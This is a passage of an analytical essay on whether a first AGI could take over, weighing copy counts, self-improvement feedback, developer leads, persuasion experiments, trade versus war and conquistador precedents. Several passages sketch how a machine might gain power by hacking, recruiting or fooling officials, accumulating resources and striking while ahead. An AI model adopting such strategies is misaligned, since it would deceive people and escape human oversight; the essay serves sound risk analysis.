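Amodei's figure of 50 million is consistent with the rest of his description, since five million copies at ten times human speed would do the work of 50 million people, provided they never had to wait for anything. It is less clear that enough chips will exist by then. At the rates from METR's tasks, even a million copies at that speed would need between 280 million and 2.8 billion tokens a second. With very long contexts, that would be 5 to 50 percent of what the world's Blackwell chips could supply at the end of 2027, assuming Epoch's growth rate. A single company might control the low end of that range but is unlikely to control the high end, and a machine as able as Amodei's might well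 cost more to run than the model Epoch used.

Amodei's imagined country also doesn't test Karnofsky's claim. Even if 50 million geniuses thinking ten times as fast as we do could take over the world, 50 million ordinary minds might not be able to.

### The agents already at work

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. They made more than a billion decisions that month. An automatic monitor checked each action before it went ahead and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month.

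These agents aren't equivalent to 30,000 employees. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), reports that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured. It "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The count of agents also excludes those run by Anthropic's customers.

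Even so, the number of copies is large compared with the number of people in AI research. Epoch estimated that the leading AI companies had around 10,000 staff combined in 2025, not all of them researchers. AI research is therefore one of the first kinds of work in which machines outnumber people, and it offers some evidence of what the extra copies achieve.

### What extra researchers add

METR used internal data and about 15 staff interviews to investigate how quickly Anthropic was developing AI. It concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to passages reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It thought that AI was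 probably responsible for most of the increase, mainly by assisting staff.

A doubling is a big change for a research company but small next to the number of agents. The comparison is rough because most of the agents depend on human direction. Outsiders also can't fully check METR's estimate, since Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

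Researchers disagree about how quickly the returns diminish. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that AI progress would double if research staff worked about five times as fast. Anthropic's estimate implied that they would have to work about 40 times as fast, which Redwood considers far too high.

The two estimates differ widely at larger scales. A thousandfold increase in research labour would make progress about 20 times as fast if each further fivefold increase doubled it again, but less than four times as fast if each doubling took a fortyfold increase. Both estimates are for making each researcher faster. Adding more researchers helps less, for the reasons Grace gave.

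One limit is that people still have to check the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* summarises one future that Anthropic considers, in which people keep control of the direction of research and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. Amdahl's law would apply to such a company, because its output could grow no faster than those 100 people could make decisions.

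METR did not find strong evidence that any such constraint would stop progress from speeding up further over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident of this. Companies could also have machines do more of the checking. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), AI systems could reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and had almost mastered the test fifteen months later.

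### Copies make the same mistakes

Having machines check one another's work helps less when they are copies of the same model. If three reviewers each miss one bug in five and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one bug in 125. But if they are copies with the same blind spots, all three will miss one bug in five, just as a single copy would.

Statisticians have a formula for the less extreme cases. Averaging n estimates whose errors have a correlation of r is as good as averaging

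n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are worth only about ten independent advisers. Giving the copies different instructions or extra training would lower the correlation, and Amodei expects groups of them to specialise. But he also points out that AI companies share many training methods and that most systems may come from a few base models, so even a rival company's machine might repeat the error.

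Shared mistakes limit how much extra copies can improve a judgement, such as whether a plan will work or a theory is true. They matter much less when the copies divide up a job. A million copies looking for security holes could each search a different network, and an attacker might need only one success. Karnofsky's scenario relies heavily on work of this kind, including breaking into computers, trading and recruiting human allies one at a time, so shared mistakes weaken his argument less than they would weaken a story about a million brilliant scientists. But the attackers would still share their weaknesses, and a trick that exposed one copy would probably work on many of the others.

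## The case that a short lead becomes unbeatable

If other companies built their own AGIs a few months after the first, people could use those machines to restrain it, as Carlsmith expects. To displace humanity, the first AGI would have to stay ahead of other machines as well as people. Some writers think it would stay ahead, because a machine that improved itself quickly enough could turn a head start of weeks into a lead that no rival could close.

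### Bostrom's frontrunner

Bostrom makes this argument in the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*. It depends on his account of how fast a system becomes more intelligent, which Brundage describes as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes mostly from human developers. After what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system does most of the work itself, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next one. Improvement then speeds up unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly.

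*Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014) summarises how the speed of takeoff could affect a race. In some of the technology races Bostrom looked at, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. If an AI went from human level to far beyond it in a week, it would finish that rise before a rival that far behind had started. In a slower takeoff the two projects would overlap, but the leader might still win, because it would reach the fastest part of its growth while the rival was in a slower part.

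Bostrom thinks that even a rival watching the leader closely would need months to change its approach. A participant in Grace's group asked why a government with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another answered that the government might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might not suit its computers.

A winner could then form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making body strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination. He thinks a machine would be more likely than a group of people to use its advantage this way, partly because people tend to avoid large risks. Few governments would accept an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed, but a machine without that caution might.

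In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares say they think a superintelligent machine would escape its makers' control no matter who built it, so a race between developers would decide only which machine took over.

But Bostrom's fraction doesn't show how much the extra effort would achieve. Grace looked for evidence that technologies improve faster when people spend more on them and, according to Brundage, found surprisingly little.

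### How far ahead one project would have to be

In a reply to Bostrom that Grace published with her summary, AI researcher Paul Christiano points out that new technologies usually spread. An invention is worth more when more people use it, so its owner normally sells or leases it. A small group that keeps an invention secret still does further research more slowly than everyone else combined.

Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then it would produce about $10 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the world's output. A company spending $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold increase to produce as much.

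One participant objected that a project could win without outproducing the world, since it might need to overcome only the main armies, or it could steal what others produce. Christiano replied that a thousandfold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought governments were more likely to seize a rich company's assets than the company was to steal theirs.

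He did allow for one shortcut, in which a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent if AI research suddenly became far more valuable than anything else. This would work only if the change took almost everyone by surprise, since otherwise others would have invested too.

### Hanson's reply to Yudkowsky

Hanson had been making a similar case for years. In 2008, he and Yudkowsky debated whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, a process they called "foom". They debated it again in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects the arguments. Hanson expected AI to develop gradually, as farming and industry did. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he pictured many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries, with each technology helping people invent others.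 He asked why one AI's discoveries wouldn't soon spread to other AIs, and why even an unfriendly AI wouldn't use them to trade instead of going to war.

The disagreement is partly about how large the discoveries are. A single huge insight could put one project far ahead, but such a lead is much less likely if progress consists of hundreds of small improvements made at different firms. Hanson, who worked in AI for nine years, says he never saw one reasonable choice of overall system design do hugely better than another, and that getting a lot of details right mattered more.

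The history of language models supports both sides. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through many small changes, as Hanson would expect. But both models use the transformer, a fairly simple design that made an enormous difference, and GPT-4 used far more computing power than GPT-3.

The transformer didn't give its inventors a lasting lead. Researchers at Google published the design in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT-3 and GPT-4 on it. Even a huge insight gives a project a lasting lead only if the project keeps it secret or has another advantage that rivals can't copy, such as more chips.

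### Kokotajlo's argument for a slow takeoff

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that there could be a single winner even in Hanson's gradual picture. He started from Christiano's prediction that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He estimated at least a 30 percent chance that one project would then be able to gain a DSA.

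Kokotajlo's evidence came from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He thought that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of beating the whole world of 1910, and he concluded that a lead of 30 years was enough to take over the world. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead would be between three years and about four months.

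A reader objected that a German army sent back to 1910 would soon have stopped working, because it depended on trade and supplies that did not yet exist. An AI company would have the same problem if its best designs needed parts that nobody could make yet.

Kokotajlo also had to explain why nobody gained such a lead during the Industrial Revolution. Britain tried to keep its new machines at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the plans. He thought one company could keep secrets for a few years more easily than a whole economy could for decades. Leaks depend on people, who wouldn't leak 10 or 100 times faster, and investors can support an AI company for years before it sells much. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

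The bomb is a mixed example, though, because the United States didn't take over the world in those four years. A participant in Grace's discussion thought it could have by attacking Soviet cities early. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army, and most of its factories, in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities would not have crippled it.

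### What a lead is worth

A simple formula shows why a lead of a few months might matter more in a faster race. Suppose capability doubles every d months and a rival follows the same path L months behind. The rival is then L/d doublings behind, so the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d)

| Lead (L) | Doubling every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
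| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2 | 16 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

A three-month lead makes little difference if capability doubles every year, but it makes the leader eight times as capable as its rivals if capability doubles every month. If four rivals, each as large as the leader, could pool their strength, the leader would need to be more than four times as capable as each of them to outmatch the group. That would take a lead of more than eight months if capability doubles every four months, but just over two months if it doubles every month.

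Christiano's 10,000-fold increase is about 13 doublings. A team would need a lead of almost four and a half years to be that far ahead if capability doubled every four months, or about 13 months if it doubled monthly.

But doubling a machine's capability may not double what it can do in the world. A system that needs half as much computation to learn has doubled its training efficiency, but a rival can match it by using twice as many chips. The formula also assumes that both projects stay on the same path. A leader might slow its rivals by lobbying for regulation that hurts them, and it would lose some of its lead if it paused its own training.

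The biggest problem is the assumption that L stays the same as d falls. In making it, Kokotajlo confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He came to think that his argument had failed for this reason, and in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he recommended leaving his essay out of a collection of the year's best posts.

Suppose a leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 new ideas a year. The rival needs three years to get where the leader is now. If progress everywhere becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 300 ideas a year and needs less than four months. The lead (L) and the doubling time (d) have both fallen to a tenth of their earlier values, so 2^(L/d) is unchanged.

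Kokotajlo compares the race to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. The same happens in the race if every project keeps all its discoveries to itself. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, most of its acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars, and its lead in seconds shrinks dramatically.

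The outcome depends on how much of the progress the leader makes itself. Kokotajlo still thinks a company would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) if it did 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He imagines such a company taking over a government through lobbying and activism rather than war, perhaps after its own AIs had taken over the company. He also thinks a DSA is probably more likely now than in earlier periods of rapid change, because leaks may not speed up as much as the technology does.

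### The gaps between developers

Leads are currently short. The median time a model spends at the top of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities is about seven weeks. A model's time at the top is how long rivals took to catch up with it, unless its own company replaced it, in which case the company's lead over rivals is longer. In May 2026, Epoch AI also estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best models.

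These figures cover released models, so they would miss a lead that a company kept secret. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to go quiet early in the takeoff and keep their discoveries for their own use. Public rankings could then become less informative as the lead became more important.

To turn these leads into factors, we need to know how fast AI is improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computation a model needs to reach a given capability. One estimate is that efficiency triples every year, doubling about every seven and a half months. The highest is that it grows tenfold a year, doubling in a little over three and a half months.

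At those rates, a four-month lead makes the leader 1.4 to 2.2 times as efficient as a rival, and a seven-week lead only 1.2 to 1.4 times. A rival with slightly more than twice as many chips could make up for either lead. Leads this short would be decisive only if AI progress became much faster and the leader were responsible for much of the speedup.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

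AI now does a much larger share of AI research. By Anthropic's own rating, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Cunningham and colleagues report that when people and models chose between research options, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview chose better than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

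The effect on the pace of progress has been much smaller. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration, and METR's estimate of a rough doubling is uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency began to improve twice as fast, a lead that stayed at four months would make the leader's algorithms about 2.1 times as efficient as its rivals', instead of 1.4 times.

Effective compute combines algorithmic efficiency with the computing power used in training. If efficiency triples each year and training compute grows fourfold, effective compute grows twelvefold, and a developer with a four-month lead has about 2.3 times as much as its rival. If the growth rate tripled, effective compute would grow twelvefold every four months, and the same lead would give the developer 12 times as much. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate would triple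 by 2029, while superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, gave 8 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when such a speed-up could sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if the numbers of researchers and chips stopped growing. They multiply three quantities:

1. How much algorithmic efficiency improves when research effort grows by 1 percent.
2. How much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable.
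3. How much more capable AI becomes when algorithmic efficiency improves.

If the product is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, the rounds get smaller and progress slows unless people keep adding researchers or chips.

They estimate the first quantity as 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third as 6.5, using Epoch's index to measure capability. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index must make research at least 15 percent more productive.

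Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained about 16 points since February 2025, when AI coding tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. The researchers think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, so the true figure may be lower.

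However, the threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Keeping their other assumptions gives these results:

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

Under the tenfold estimate, 9 percent would already be enough. The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average wouldn't show. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points raised productivity by 19 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the returns are increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation is better evidence that this acceleration had not begun by mid-2026 than that it is far away.

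### What could stop the acceleration

Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be brief. Suppose AI can reduce only half the cost of training a model. Even if that half fell to zero, training would still cost half as much as before, so efficiency could at most double. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to computing costs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists other limits, including energy, data and the time experiments take, and stresses that a feedback loop does not by itself imply runaway growth.

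A leader might also lack the chips to use its discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic improvements have helped mostly at large scale. In an extreme version of their model, better algorithms stop helping once they outpace the available computing power. A company whose AI invented much better training methods would then have to wait for more chips, which would give its rivals time to catch up.

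Cunningham and colleagues also think AI could improve rapidly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as writing faster code, but slowly at messier ones. A company could then have a huge lead in AI research without a similar lead in strategy or persuasion. In Danaher's terms, it would have the advantage required for an intelligence explosion but not the one required for doom. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a small technical gap between companies could grow into a large gap in power.

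### When discoveries spread

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a similar threshold to study several developers at once. For a single developer, his formula is

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a better AI increases research productivity, χ is the share of that increase that carries through testing and training to the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one generation of models to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

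Spending more on research makes progress faster in this model but doesn't change R. It also can't make a small extra gain grow by more than a factor of R per development cycle, because each improvement has to go into a new AI model before it can help with further research. With a six-month cycle and an R of 1.5, such a gain would take more than ten months to double. Doubling every month would require an R above 64 or a much shorter cycle.

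Burtsev finds that a whole industry can be above the threshold even when every company in it is below. For example, each of two companies might turn a gain of 10 into a further gain of 6 for itself and 6 for its rival. Neither could sustain the acceleration alone, because its own gains would shrink from 10 to 6. Together they turn 10 into 12, so the industry accelerates. But the rival gains as much as the company that made the discovery, so the leader doesn't pull further ahead.

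When the companies in Burtsev's simulation share little, their capabilities gradually drift apart, as Bostrom's argument requires, and the first company takes about six years to get from AGI to superintelligence. When they share most of their discoveries, it takes less than three years. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they aren't forecasts, but they suggest that secrecy could slow the takeoff. A company that kept its discoveries to itself would protect its lead, but if its rivals did the same, it would lose the help of their research, and everyone else could have more time to respond.

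## The case that mental ability is not power

Most sceptics of the early-advantage claim accept that machines will outdo people at a great many mental tasks. They doubt the second of the four steps, that being ahead gives the machines power. Their main reason is that even if a project stayed ahead of every rival, its machine could still need other people for money, permission and access.

### Where power comes from

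In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect AI to change the world as profoundly as electricity did, but over decades and as a tool that people can control. They consider "intelligence" too imprecise a concept to reason with. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they split it into capability and power. Roughly, capability is what a system can do when someone uses it, and power is how much it can change the world around it.

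Like the critics of the comparison with apes, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor credit humanity's power over the planet to better tools and more knowledge, not better brains. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that AI is itself one of those tools. They argue that it is a mistake to compare a future machine with an unaided human, because each advance in AI also increases what people can do.

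Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. A medical AI might redesign itself a thousand times and become the best diagnostician in the world, but it would still need a regulator's approval and a hospital willing to use it. They doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence because a better technical design doesn't remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying a powerful system.

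But many of those obstacles are decisions that people make, and a capable enough machine might persuade, bribe or fool the people who make them. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few real-world tasks at which machines could outperform people by as much as they do at chess. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

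Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected our ancestors for accurate forecasting, so it would be odd if humans had reached the limit of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that their claim is about the limits of the data, not of human biology. A trained team with good polls and simple software may already be close to the lowest error the data allow, in which case a cleverer forecaster with the same data would gain little.

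In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan called their framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". One candidate is AI that improves itself, though he isn't very worried about that possibility. But the history of electricity won't do much to persuade anyone who expects the first AGI to cause such a break. A critic in *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly objects that the effects of AI may be gradual only at first.

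In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The person he was talking to asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, and Patel concedes that it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Under this definition, intelligent machines are necessarily powerful, but we can't tell whether a machine trained to write code is intelligent. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, we can test the machine for it, but the link to power is weak, since physicists have that skill and don't run the world.

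Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate. Grace similarly argues in her AI Impacts essay that money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty help people gain power, besides intelligence. She knows of no reason why a lead in intelligence must eventually outweigh a lack of all the others. She observes that elephants are much cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. The example is less reassuring if we include humans, since in many places elephants survive only because people protect them.

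Patel's other evidence fits the sceptics' case less well. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a country's average IQ predicts its success much better than a person's IQ predicts their income, though estimates of national IQ are contested. If ability mainly benefits groups, it could greatly benefit machines that arrive in millions of copies. One of Patel's readers objected that thousands of cooperating copies could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people.

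Patel himself expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways". This could displace humans gradually, without any single machine outwitting them.

### Short-range and long-range work

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept for the sake of argument that a machine could far exceed all humans in many fields. They ask where that lead would be most valuable, and divide work by how soon anyone can judge the result. Engineers can test a bridge design before building the bridge, but nobody can be confident about a company's ten-year strategy until the company has tried it.

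Barak and Edelman expect machines to do best at short-range work, because complicated systems become unpredictable at long range however clever the forecaster is. For example, if small errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times as precisely keeps the forecast useful for only about 20 more days, the time it takes errors to double ten times. Measuring them a million times as precisely adds about 40 days. If politics and markets behave even partly like this, a machine with an enormous lead in analysis would see only slightly further ahead than its opponents.

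Amodei expects a great deal from AI, but he accepts part of this argument. *Machines of Loving Grace* lists intrinsic complexity among the limits on what intelligence can achieve, because some systems are too chaotic for even the most powerful AI to predict much better than people can today.

Barak and Edelman also look at who leads human organisations. They use data on Swedish men who took cognitive tests for the army and later entered prominent occupations.

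| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 0.6 |
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 0.4 |

About 80 percent of men score below 0.85. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above the mean.

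The same figures also give some support to the other side, because the heads of larger firms scored higher, so ability does seem to matter somewhat. The scores in the table span less than one standard deviation. A machine might differ from all these men by much more than they differ from one another, and we can't infer what would happen then from data on Swedish managers.

Barak and Edelman's most important point is that a machine trying to take control would face people who have AI of their own, including systems that write code, look for intruders and advise on decisions. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI, and doubt that the second would have much of an advantage. Its AI chief executive might devise a brilliant plan that nobody could explain, but a sensible board wouldn't follow it blindly. They argue that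 machines could take control only if systems with long-term goals were far more useful in several key fields than systems that only do short tasks.

Such partnerships may stop being useful, as they seem to have in chess. Barak and Edelman acknowledge in a footnote that teams of humans and chess engines used to beat engines playing alone. Organisers have held no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. Business is much less predictable than chess, so human judgement may stay useful for longer. But a chief executive who has to approve every decision could slow the firm down, and a fully automated rival wouldn't have that delay.

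Barak and Edelman argue that long-range strategy will be hard to train, because in reinforcement learning a model may have to complete a long series of actions before it gets any reward. If each action has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, the model finishes a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. Developers can reduce the problem by rewarding progress along the way, but only where someone can recognise progress.

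One reader of the essay pointed out that a machine needs to find only one long-range strategy that beats us. Another noted that scientists also make long-range plans. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

A machine might not need a long-range strategy to gain power. It could take one good opportunity after another, because more money, computing power and access to other systems would be useful whatever happened next. Each step could be the kind of short-range work that Barak and Edelman expect machines to do very well. Their best reply is that the defenders would do it very well too. For example, people could use AI to write software that comes with a mathematical proof of its security, which would also protect them from human hackers.

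### Trade instead of war

Even a machine that could overpower humanity might do better by leaving us alone. The researcher Matthew Barnett argues that a capable AI could either try to seize everything or work, trade and grow rich within the law. War destroys things that both sides could have used, and the attacker might lose. Barnett adds that if people are easy to defeat, they also pose little threat, so a machine gains less by defeating them. He tentatively put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at about 10 percent.

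A simple model shows when his argument works. Suppose a machine has a probability p of winning a war, the war destroys a fraction c of the world's wealth, and the winner takes the rest. The machine can expect to gain

p(1 − c)

from fighting, so it should prefer peace if peace gives it a larger share than that.

| Machine's position | Chance of winning (p) | Wealth destroyed (c) | Least it should accept | Most humans could keep |
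|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| Evenly matched | 50% | 30% | 35% | 65% |
| Much stronger | 95% | 10% | 85.5% | 14.5% |
| Almost unbeatable | 99.9% | 1% | 98.9% | 1.1% |

Barnett is right that a peaceful bargain is always available in this model, because war destroys something. Even in the last row, both sides do better if humans keep 1 percent than if they fight. If the economy had grown a hundredfold by then, that 1 percent would be as much as the whole world has today. But the terms get steadily worse for humans as the machine grows stronger, and a machine in the last row has no reason to settle for the terms it accepted in the second row.

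Promises are hard to believe when the balance of power may shift. People might agree to share power with a machine while the sides are evenly matched, but nobody could hold the machine to that agreement once it was stronger. The machine would face a similar risk, because a government could tax away or confiscate its wealth while it was still weak, or developers could build a new AGI with different goals. If it expected people to catch up, it would have a reason to strike while it was ahead.

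The damage from a war may also matter less to a machine than to us. If it planned to use the resources of the solar system for millions of years, a war that set it back 50 years might seem minor. But the model includes only wealth, and a machine that cared about people, or about keeping its word, might never consider an attack.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose to make peace more attractive by changing the law. An AI can't own anything now, so it gains nothing of its own from peace, and even a small chance of winning a war would be worth more to it. People who understand this have a reason to shut the machine down first. Salib and Goldstein call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking even though both would be better off at peace.

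One proposal would give AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. Many small trades would then give both sides something to lose from conflict. In a bargaining model, these rights increase what the machine gets from peace, which helps most while it is weaker than humans or evenly matched with them. The rights do less once the machine is so strong that no court could enforce a judgment against it. The prospect of future trade would still restrain it as long as people had something it wanted, such as physical labour.

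The proposal could also make gradual displacement more likely. Suppose AIs used their new rights to acquire 95 percent of the world's capital within a few years but had no vote. Governments would be tempted to take the capital back, and the AIs would want political power to protect it. Barnett thinks societies can avoid a violent break if their institutions adapt in time, but it is hard to think of a precedent for handing over so much power so quickly without violence.

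### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Newcomers with no recognised authority have sometimes gained a great deal of power very fast. Kokotajlo cites the conquests of the early sixteenth century to argue that a small force with a moderate advantage can topple a much larger society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men.

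But Cortés defeated the Aztecs with far more than 500 men. They drove him out of their capital in 1520, and he returned with tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities that wanted to end Aztec rule. By then smallpox had killed many people in the capital, including a new emperor. Pizarro reached Peru after an epidemic and a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother. Without disease and local allies, a few hundred Spaniards would probably have lost.

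Disease explains less in Kokotajlo's third case, in which the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515, because the people there already lived with much the same diseases as Europeans. But Albuquerque had local help at Goa, and he captured ports that his ships could reach and left the great inland states alone.

The precedents are less impressive as military feats because the conquerors had allies, but they are still relevant to AI. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons of their own for joining Cortés. Machines could also look for allies among rival governments, companies or political movements, and those allies might think they were using the machines.

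The Spaniards' advantages over the Aztecs and Incas were steel, horses, guns and ships, and Pizarro also knew what Cortés had done before him. We have no reason to think the Spaniards were cleverer than the people they conquered. A machine would first need factories or human helpers to turn its mental lead into advantages of this kind. It would also face people who had built and studied it, whereas the Aztecs had first seen Spaniards only a few years before the conquest.

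Pizarro's success fits Patel's account of power surprisingly well. Atahualpa kept giving orders for months as a prisoner, and his subjects brought a roomful of gold for his ransom. Pizarro gained control of an empire's resources by controlling one man whom millions obeyed. A machine with no authority of its own might likewise gain some by influencing the people who have it.

### How well AI persuades people

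Barak and Edelman doubt that a great lead in intelligence helps much with persuasion. They point out that people are far cleverer than dogs but still struggle to talk a dog into giving up a bone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) now provides much better evidence, from four experiments by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other institutions, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people.

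In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, usually for about 14 minutes, with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The best human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

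| Human persuaders | Shift towards the proposal, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Across the first two experiments, no individual human's estimated persuasiveness was higher than the AI's average.

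The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and knowledge. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater needed about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to replies of human length at human speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could rarely tell them apart.

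This is a clear example of machines gaining influence over people through broad knowledge and quick recall, and it counts against the view that machines have little to gain in persuasion. It is a weaker test of Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their own interests, because nobody in the policy experiments gave up anything by changing their mind.

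In the closest test, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, while those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. Donors gave up real money, but persuading people to give a few pence to a children's charity, which most would regard as a good thing to do, is very different from persuading an official to hand over a password.

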